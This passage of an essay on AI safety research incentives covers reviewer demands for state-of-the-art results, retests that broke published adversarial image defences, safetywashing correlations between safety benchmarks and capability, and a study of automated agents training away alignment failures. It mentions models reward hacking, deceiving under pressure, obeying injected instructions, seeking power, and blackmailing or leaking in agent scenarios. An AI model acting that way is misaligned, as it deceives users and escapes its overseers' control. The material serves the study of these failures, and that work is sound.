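The study also gives some evidence of how much such rules achieve. Two pairs of doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews using the service's guidelines, and one pair also had the lazy passages marked. Judges thought that pair's versions followed the guidelines better in 75% of comparisons, and the other pair's in 20%. Students who had only the guidelines often moved a complaint from the "weaknesses" section to the "comments" section to soften it, instead of rethinking it. With four students, this is only suggestive. But ICLR's sentence about state-of-the-art results is the same kind of general guideline,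 and a reviewer could comply with it by labelling the same complaint differently.

ACL Rolling Review takes papers in several rounds a year instead of at one big annual deadline, yet its reviewers evidently still favor more experiments. Rolling review might therefore ease deadline pressure without changing this preference.

### The case against SOTA-chasing

Complaints about chasing benchmark records in machine learning predate most of the safety papers they now concern. In 2019 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt objected that authors often failed to identify the source of their gains, and credited a new design for improvements that came from careful tuning. They blamed incentives that reward short-term success and the field's rapid growth, which had left it short of experienced reviewers. In 2022 Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni blamed SOTA-chasing, the pursuit of state-of-the-art results,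 on a lack of leadership and unreliable reviewing. They thought it was crowding out more promising work.

Also in 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published their annotations of the values that authors appealed to in 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers. Only 15% explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. These figures are good evidence of what influential authors chose to emphasise in those years, but much weaker evidence of what reviewers wanted, because authors might stress performance for readers, employers or themselves.

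The newest version of the critique is YongKyung Oh's ICML position paper, *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). Oh proposes several reasons why authors keep overclaiming although everyone knows that benchmark rankings are unreliable. Pressure to publish rewards bold claims and puts authors who hedge at a disadvantage, readers tend to take "ranks first on this benchmark" to mean "is better", and conferences don't penalise claims that go beyond the evidence. Oh also takes seriously the reply that reviewers routinely ask for state-of-the-art comparisons however modestly a paper is framed, which makes it rational for any one author to follow the custom. Because individual authors can't change it by themselves, Oh calls on conferences to act.

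These explanations are plausible, but Oh doesn't test them. Oh measures how many accepted papers have "state-of-the-art" in the abstract. Between 2021 and 2025, the share often exceeded 30% at major AI conferences. But a paper can use the phrase without claiming a state-of-the-art result. For example, the count would include a safety paper that reports breaking the defences of state-of-the-art chatbots. And if the share is about a third, most accepted papers don't use the phrase in their abstracts.

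### Asking for a gain and asking for a comparison

Reviewers make two demands that critics often confuse. One is that a paper must beat earlier methods to be worth publishing, which excludes most conceptual papers and negative results. The other is that authors who claim to have beaten earlier methods must show it in a fair test. This second demand applies only to authors who make a comparative claim, and they can always meet it by claiming less.

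ICLR gives reviewers a sample review in which the reviewer recommends rejecting a paper on temporal-difference learning, a way for a program to learn to predict future rewards. An existing method called DQN had done better than the new one on the video game Pong, so the reviewer asks whether the authors had tuned DQN properly on the other tasks, where the new method had won. The reviewer also objects that all the methods in one experiment ran with the same step size, a setting that might happen to suit the new method. The authors could answer both points by tuning the older methods and reporting the results, even if they showed a smaller lead.

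A reviewer who complains about "weak baselines" could be making either demand, so the figures from Kargaran and colleagues can't show how much reviewers want records. Their categories include unfair comparisons, where authors tuned their own method and not the others, but the frequent complaint is the vaguer one about insufficient or weak baselines. A reviewer might write it because the authors compared their method with something nobody uses, or because a stronger method exists and the reviewer wants to see it beaten.

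Oh shows why the demand for a fair comparison is sound. Authors usually declare a new state of the art when their method has the best average over a benchmark's tasks. Oh applies three further tests to each pair of methods:

- Effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. A value of 0.2 or less fails.
- Win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader actually wins. A value of 0.6 or less fails.
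- Breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks that someone would have to remove to erase the lead. A value of 0.2 or less fails.

Gatekeeper, the invented jailbreak filter with a five-point gain, shows how these tests work. Suppose its 500 test prompts include 100 for each of five kinds of jailbreak. Gatekeeper beats the best earlier method by 33 points on role-play prompts and loses by 2 points on each of the other four kinds. Its average lead is (33 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 2) / 5, or 5 points, as the results table reported. The standard deviation of the lead is about 15.7 points, so the effect size is 0.32, which passes. But Gatekeeper wins on only one of the five kinds, a win rate of 0.2, and removing that kind reverses the ranking, so the breakdown point is also 0.2. Gatekeeper fails on both of these measures. A company that mostly faces the other four kinds of jailbreak would be slightly worse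 off with it.

Oh ran the tests on ten public leaderboards for language, speech, vision, video, tabular data and forecasting, comparing up to 20 of the top models on each, for a total of about 1,700 pairs. The share of pairs in which the higher-ranked model failed at least one test ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU, a well-known 57-subject exam for language models, to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. On the MMLU leaderboard, first and second place were 0.08% apart. Failures on MMLU were most common among the top ten models, whose makers are most likely to claim a record. The failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

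One objection is that it is easy to fail when missing any one of three thresholds is enough. Oh replies that the thresholds are lenient, and that on MMLU the overall rate stayed above 30% when any single threshold moved. A more basic objection is that if a benchmark combines very different tasks, a user may want a method that is superb at some and mediocre at others. An uneven lead is then information about the method, not a reason to doubt it. Oh accepts that a best average can help people choose a model, but objects to calling that model state of the art without mentioning the unevenness.

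None of this requires a new experiment. The authors already have the score for each task, so they can report how often their method won, or write "lowest average error" instead of "state of the art". Oh asks reviewers to check whether the wording fits the numbers, and to think twice before writing "compare with the latest SOTA" or "add more baselines". Such requests can push authors to seek a lead that may not hold up when more modest wording would have fixed the problem, so a careful reviewer might ask for fewer experiments.

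But some comparisons do need more work. Readers can't tell from per-task scores whether the authors tuned a rival method badly, as the sample reviewer suspected. Finding out requires tuning it properly, which takes computing time that a team may not have before a deadline. Negative results need the same work, since a method may have failed only because it was set up badly. Anyone who wants conferences to publish more negative results should want reviewers to question authors closely about the set-up.

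A safety paper also needs more than a fair comparison. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) ranks five claims from weakest to strongest: a method got a certain score, it beats named rivals under matched conditions, the new idea caused the gain, the gain survives in new situations, and the method makes progress on the real problem. A leaderboard normally supports at most the first two. Reviewers who ask for baselines and ablations are checking the second and third, whereas people who want to deploy Gatekeeper care mostly about the last two. Even fair requests for baselines could take a team's time away from testing whether its filter stops a determined attacker.

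### The missing figures for safety papers

None of these studies reports results for safety papers separately. Kargaran and colleagues cover everything submitted to ICLR, Purkayastha and colleagues cover language processing and warn that their categories would need adapting for ICLR, and none of Oh's ten leaderboards is a safety benchmark. Reviewers could plausibly be harsher or more lenient on safety papers than on the average paper. A team working on a new kind of risk may have no earlier method to compare with, and a reviewer from another area may count that as a fault. But a reviewer who thinks the risk is important may forgive limited experiments more readily than in a paper about image compression.

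ICLR's public reviews would allow a reasonable first study. Researchers could sort the safety submissions into method papers, new measurements, conceptual papers and negative results, then compare the scores and complaints for each type. They would have to record "no gain over earlier methods" separately from "unfair comparison", and note whether each paper had claimed a gain. This would show whether conceptual safety papers get lower scores, but not why, because those papers might be worse.

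An experiment could help identify the reason. Each reviewer would receive one of two versions of the same safety paper, which would differ only in whether the method beats the best earlier result or falls slightly short of it, with the claims worded to match. If the version that falls short got clearly lower scores, reviewers would be rewarding papers for beating the earlier result, against ICLR's written rule. The experiment would not capture the papers that researchers never write because they expect a bad reception, and those may be most of what worries the critics.

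## Image-classifier defences whose gains failed on retest

Published reviews don't show whether the gains in accepted papers were real. The best-documented case of published safety gains that didn't last involves methods for protecting classifiers, mostly programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". In 2018 and 2020, other scientists retested 22 of these methods and found that 20 gave less protection than originally reported.

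### What robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a classifier that recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it labels the same picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini admits that nobody is going to carry out this particular attack, but he studies such attacks because they help to estimate the worst case. If a deliberate attacker can't make a system fail, chance alone is unlikely to.

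A defence is a way of making a model resist these attacks, and researchers score it by its robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = test images the model gets right under every allowed change ÷ all test images

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including which changes to an image are allowed. In the most common one, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 possible settings, so nobody can try every combination. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that causes an error, and count an image as safe if the search fails.

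A defence's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020). If an attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, the measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a better attack fools the same classifier on 900, the figure is 10%. Researchers who propose a defence normally choose the attacks used to test it. They can get a benchmark gain from a stronger defence or from a weaker attack, and they may not know which.

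### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

ICLR announced its accepted papers in January 2018. Three days later Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student, claimed on a web page to have broken seven of the new defences, according to a Wired article that Zeus News quotes. The work may have begun earlier, because ICLR posts submissions during review.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted 13 defence papers at the conference and retested all nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. They tested each defence under its own paper's threat model, using only the kind of attacker that paper said it could stop. Six of the nine defences failed completely and a seventh failed partly.

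| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy on retest | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before the model classifies it | 46% | 9% | The authors thought a test of the whole system too difficult and costly |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% | The authors called a broader test "computationally impossible" |
| Thermometer encoding, which recodes colour values in steps, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | The authors' own attack was too weak |

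All seven defences had the same flaw. Most attacks use the gradient to find the small changes to an image that would most increase the model's error. These defences made the gradient useless, some by design and some by accident, so the standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

Some of the original results already suggested a problem. An attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who doesn't. But the thermometer paper reported 80% accuracy against the informed attacker and only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different model. A reviewer who knew the field could have noticed this without running any experiments.

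The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on retest. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept only 30%, so adding the encoding apparently made adversarial training less effective. A ranking by the papers' reported scores would have put thermometer encoding far ahead of the defence that did better on retest.

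### Thirteen more in 2020

The field had learned from earlier failures to expect authors to use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence under test. Almost no defence papers used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences they tested, which came from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences.

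The size of the drop varied a lot. k-Winners-Take-All fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, hardly better than the 42.5% its authors had reported for the same model without the defence. A detector built from adversarially trained models fell from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the detector to survive because its authors "seemed to have done everything right".

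They chose the thirteen defences because each illustrated a different idea, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But they chose them before knowing the outcomes and reported every case. Authors from twelve of the papers replied, and all confirmed the results.

### Why authors test too gently

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), a blog post about that retest, Carlini complains that someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, since in his experience conferences don't accept negative results. He doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately doing a bad evaluation.

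Authors choose which attacks their defence has to withstand, and a deadline gives them more reason to avoid tougher ones. Suppose a team has two weeks left before the NeurIPS deadline and a defence that withstands the usual attacks. If the team builds a tougher attack and the defence survives, the paper becomes a bit more convincing. If the defence fails, the team has nothing comparable to submit and has to wait for ICLR.

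Authors may sincerely believe that their defence works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this is an easy conclusion to reach after a lot of effort, especially once the standard attacks have failed. They advise authors to switch at that point to trying as hard as possible to show that their defence is ineffective.

Carlini thinks too few reviewers can catch the flaws that authors miss. He estimates that each of the three conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defences at the time. If a conference received 75, all of them flawed, and reviewers missed the flaw in one in ten, it could accept seven or eight broken defences. He also complains, without saying how many cases he has seen, that reviewers reject good papers that claim protection only against a limited attacker, which would favour the boldest claims.

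### Deadlines, reviewers or a hard problem

Lack of time is probably not the main explanation. Carlini and three colleagues retested all thirteen defences in two months, and by 2024 he said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked. A 14-week project has enough time for such testing. Most teams lacked his experience, and a newcomer might need far longer, so a deadline would hurt inexperienced teams most. Adaptive attacks also became standard between 2017 and 2020 while the conferences kept their deadlines.

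In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper claiming that its defence kept accuracy above 60% on pictures of handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square. With ten digits to choose from, no classifier can then get more than 10% right, so the reviewers could have rejected the claim without an experiment. Carlini corrected an error in the test code, and the accuracy dropped to 0% (*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, 2024). The same conference had accepted another impossible claim the year before. Carlini concludes that the reviewers were either unable to review properly or too overworked to do so.

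That example also shows that the problem isn't confined to machine learning conferences. Slides for Carlini's keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* list broken defences from security and computer vision conferences, as well as from ICLR and NeurIPS, between 2016 and 2018. Those conferences have deadlines and busy reviewers too, so the list doesn't rule out either as a cause. But defences are also hard to test, because a defender has to show that no attack works, while a critic needs only one that does. This difficulty seems the best explanation for the detector that fell from 30% to 11%, since its authors had tested it carefully.

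Better evidence could separate these causes. Researchers could run the same attacks on accepted and rejected defences. If the accepted ones fell further below their reported robustness, that would suggest that reviewers favour inflated scores. To measure the effect of deadlines, researchers could compare conference papers with papers that equally experienced authors sent to journals with rolling review. If defences kept failing after specialists had tested them before publication, without a deadline, the most likely cause would be the difficulty of the problem.

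The closest existing study is *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 defences presented at recent conferences. Almost every model scored lower than its paper had reported. Because the defences all came from conferences, the study can't show how those in rejected or journal papers would have done. Researchers aren't rewarded for breaking their own defences, and honest mistakes are easy to make on this problem. For now, this explains more of the failed retests than conference deadlines do.

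### Published refutations and a shared test

The conferences published the corrections as well as the mistakes. ICML gave the paper by Athalye and colleagues one of its two best paper awards in 2018. The award came with a second talk, and Carlini says in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) that he devoted it entirely to advice on testing. NeurIPS published the paper by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. These conferences do accept negative results, but both papers broke many defences by other people and drew general lessons from them. A team that breaks only its own unpublished method two weeks before the deadline has much less to offer.

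RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, addresses the incentive more directly. Its organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves, so a defence's authors no longer choose the test. They flag results that may be too high and list any lower score that someone else finds. The leaderboard also has no closing date. Croce and colleagues note that the 2017 and 2018 NeurIPS contests had deadlines and could show only the best defences at the time.

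Scores on RobustBench have been much more reliable. In 2021 the top model for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in its authors' own tests, a gap of 0.02 points, compared with 37 for PixelDefend. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best of 98 models had reached 75.28% by July 2026. Adversarial training had reached 47% in 2018 under almost the same limit on pixel changes, so the gain is substantial and probably real, but smaller than people once hoped. In 2024 Carlini described progress since 2020 as a plateau and said that the earlier trend had pointed to about 90% by then.

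The organisers achieved this reliability partly by excluding defences that standard attacks can't test fairly, including any that use randomness. Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that it only partly succeeded against two of the four defences both groups had tested, while their own attacks broke those two completely.

Small pixel changes are a proxy for what real attackers might do. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited but useful, because a model that fails against it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. It is therefore a sensible first test, but someone choosing a system to deploy would need others too.

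They would also need to know how accurately an ordinary model classifies unaltered images, a baseline that defence papers usually leave out but Bunzel supplied. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Across all 98 models, the average shortfall is 12 points, or 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Higher robust accuracy is therefore not just a by-product of better image recognition, as higher scores on some other safety benchmarks may be.

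Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 has found much the same weakness as in the early image defences. Protections that did well in one test often did far worse on unfamiliar prompts or on a different model, according to Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

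## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

The failed image defences had inflated scores, but an accurate score can also mislead if it rises whenever a model becomes more capable overall. Suppose a company trains a larger chatbot that does better on a test of truthfulness. The company may have done no work on truthfulness, and its competitors' larger models may have improved just as much.

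In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how often safety benchmarks rise with general capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2024 datasets and benchmarks track. The models they tested are now far out of date, and so are the exact figures, but the method is simple enough for anyone to repeat on newer models.

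### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues tested 26 openly available chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 results into one capability score. This method finds the weighted mix of results that varies most between models, called the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, all scored so that higher meant safer.

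Five invented models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | −2.12 | 35% | 70% |
| B | 40% | 60% | −0.35 | 48% | 85% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 0 | 60% | 55% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 0.35 | 55% | 80% |
| E | 80% | 90% | 2.12 | 72% | 62% |

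The maths and reading columns each have a standard deviation of 20 points. Model A is 30 points below average on both, or −1.5 standard deviations. With two benchmarks that tend to rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of 1/√2, so A's capability score is (−1.5 − 1.5)/√2, or −2.12. With 12 benchmarks, the weights differ and a computer has to find them.

The Spearman rank correlation then measures how well two rankings agree:

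ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ ranges from 1, when the two rankings are the same, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. On the truthfulness quiz only C and D swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For jailbreaks Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3. A company that replaced model B with model E would gain 24 points on truthfulness without working on truthfulness, but would lose 23 points on jailbreaks.

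Ren and colleagues give their correlations as percentages, so 0.9 would be 90%, and treat anything below 40% as low. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

### Which benchmarks followed capability

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
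| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text games that reward ruthlessness | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
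| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. For many of these, training compute predicted the scores about as well as the capability score did. QuALITY counts as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do.

A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to how closely its scores correlate with general capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether models know what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests whether they avoid doing it. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions whose text doesn't contain the answer and another whose text does. The correlation was −37.3% for the first set and 76.8% for the second set, which is mostly a reading test. The BBQ paper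 included the second set only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety result.

Sometimes the scoring rule is the reason. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score, on which lower is better, gives

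Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where c is the stated confidence and p is the share of correct answers. The first term measures calibration and is zero for both models. The second is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate one appears better calibrated. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and calibration as measured by the Brier score. With a measure that leaves out the second term, the correlation was only 20.1%.

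In image classification, resistance to the small pixel changes that the defences targeted had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy.

The strongly negative result for WMDP follows almost by definition, since a model loses points for each correct answer. Training a more capable model can't raise the score, so Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing. But a company could raise the score by releasing a less capable model, so WMDP scores also need to be reported with a capability score.

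### What the correlation leaves open

A property can be vital to safety even if it improves with general capability. A model that gives the right dose of a medicine is safer than one that doesn't, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues largely agree. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a blog post about the paper, they write that the ideal training technique would make as many safety properties as possible rise with capability. But they argue that safety researchers should spend their effort elsewhere if companies will improve a property anyway by making models more capable.

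That advice is sound only if the correlation lasts, and it may not. The post mentions that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicts the same pattern for sycophancy. It also concedes that a highly correlated benchmark may miss the point at which safety stops improving with capability. A quiz about common misconceptions, for example, can't show what a very capable model would do if it had something to gain by lying. Rising TruthfulQA scores are therefore not a good reason to stop working on honesty.

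The correlations also compare different models, whereas a typical method paper compares versions of the same one. If every row in Gatekeeper's table uses the same chatbot, a more capable chatbot can't explain the five-point gain. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant helps, but they don't trust researchers to keep doing it, so they would prefer benchmarks with the control built in. Early work on recognising damaged images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

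Safetywashing is a bigger danger in a company's announcement of a new model than in a conference paper with proper baselines. Ren and colleagues suggest three causes: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. None of these involves deadlines or reviewers, but conferences could help by asking for each new safety benchmark's correlation with general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

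A reader of the blog post pointed out that a rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are. If five models scored between 80.1% and 80.5% in exact order of capability, the correlation would be perfect, but the difference would be too small to advertise as progress. A benchmark is open to safetywashing only if greater capability changes its score noticeably.

### Later tests of the finding

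Newer studies support the general warning, but the individual correlations have been unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. They measured capability with MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they enlarged the group to 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16. Capability's correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among the original models and 0.34 in the larger group, whereas Ren and colleagues had found a negative correlation with different models and jailbreaks.

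Small samples explain some of this. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is a better sample than seven, but many came from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

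The scoring rule again affected the result for R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found a correlation with MMLU of 0.71 when they gave accuracy on safe and unsafe records equal weight, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records. On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

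Other researchers have found little connection between capability and safe behaviour. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between safety and a popular rating of general quality was about 0.10. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where models had better general language ability, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, so a model that was unusually good at German, given its general level, was no harder to attack in German.

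Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that models ranked similarly across capability benchmarks with the same label, but not across safety benchmarks with the same label. The researchers don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "safety" may cover several unrelated things. But a model that improves on one of these safety benchmarks may not improve on another.

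Different kinds of good behaviour may still have something in common beyond capability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) took results from a set of alignment tests, subtracted what capability could predict, and applied principal component analysis to the remainder. The first component explained 28.8% of the remaining variation, more than the roughly 15% to 21% expected by chance, but most of the variation was still unexplained.

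### The case for putting a number on safety

Ren and colleagues still want more measurement. They object to poorly chosen benchmarks, but they are most critical of people who set research priorities by argument alone. The case for measured safety research deserves a full statement because critics of conferences often treat it as mere convenience.

A metric lets researchers work on a safety problem without sharing the worry behind it, knowing the people who first raised it or accepting a theory about future AI. They can download the test, try an idea and see whether it scores better than the last one. Machine learning has many thousands of researchers who are good at this, and far fewer who can tell a deep argument about superintelligence from a shallow one. Researchers can also use a metric to detect improvements too small to notice by reading answers, and these add up. Automatic scoring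 is cheaper and faster than human judgement and usually less noisy, so a team can test many more ideas.

Supporters add that the field has a poor record of predicting what will work. Computer vision researchers spent years treating sight as a problem in applied mathematics, and then large datasets and neural networks overtook most of that work. A safety researcher in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique people still use today, but could have built a dataset that lasted. On this view, a good benchmark is like a wind tunnel, a simplified setting close enough to the real one that researchers can learn from it.

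Measurement can also show that a plausible theory is wrong. For most of the areas they studied, Ren and colleagues wrote out the usual arguments for and against working on them. One argument is that resistance to attack will come with intelligence, because no superintelligence would fall for a trivial trick. Another is that attackers will get smarter as fast as defenders. The data matched neither argument, since more capable models did better on older sets of tricky text but not on jailbreaks.

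*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) offers a more modest defence. Outsiders checked several well-known agent benchmarks and found that they needed substantial correction, which the paper takes as a sign that the field is maturing. The papers on image defences support this view. Other scientists could prove them wrong only because they had made numerical claims.

These arguments are strong support for measuring whatever can be measured well, but a weaker case against conceptual work, because somebody has to decide what to measure. Philosophers distinguished knowing what is right from doing it long before AI, and that distinction seems to explain the results for ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on it without data, but it helped them decide where to look. They also credit early conceptual work with the idea of corrigibility, a system's tendency to let people correct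 it or switch it off.

Current safety benchmarks also cover risks unevenly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They credit benchmarks with advancing the field, but found that 81% tested only for risks that people had already defined, and 79% mainly counted passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, so on the rest, a model that gives away one working recipe for a nerve agent could score better than one that is rude twice.

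### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the most direct test so far of what researchers can gain by raising safety scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against the intentions of its makers or users, and assigned five AI agents to work on each. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. Each agent then saw its own score and those of the other four, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

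Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 has a closed fraction of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions, found by multiplying them together and, for three benchmarks, taking the cube root. If one of the three shows no improvement, the whole result is zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing very well on a single test.

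The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that one additional benchmark would serve as a hidden test. The researchers also retrained larger models with the selected methods.

| Failure | Gap closed | Hidden test | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed goal) | 96% | Choices in text games | 2× |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | A different deception benchmark | 4.5× |
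| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent using tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of the same benchmark | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
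| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who keep pushing back | 2× |

The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, and the gains held on the larger models. They also mostly held in audits by another AI system, Petri, which invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The hidden tests for privacy and power seeking are weaker evidence than the others because they came from a benchmark the agents had already worked on. The prompt injection test is stronger evidence because the agents had trained against hidden instructions in plain text, while the final test involved tools.

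A more capable starting model can't explain these gains, because each comparison started from the same model. Training could also have made the models less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, but they used so few test questions that they could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some of the added safety may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness that the check was too coarse to confirm.

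The human comparison group was 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had to submit a plan without trying it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. A person who could run 150 experiments would also do better than on the first try. The agents' advantage may therefore be mainly persistence, but that is much of what it takes to raise a benchmark score. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. For deception, the best human idea and the best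 automated one were similar, as both involved training the model to give the same answers under pressure as it would without pressure.

### What a benchmark gain is worth now

Agents that optimized only for a score produced methods that also worked on hidden tests. This counts against the harshest view of benchmark research, that people who chase a score learn nothing about safety.

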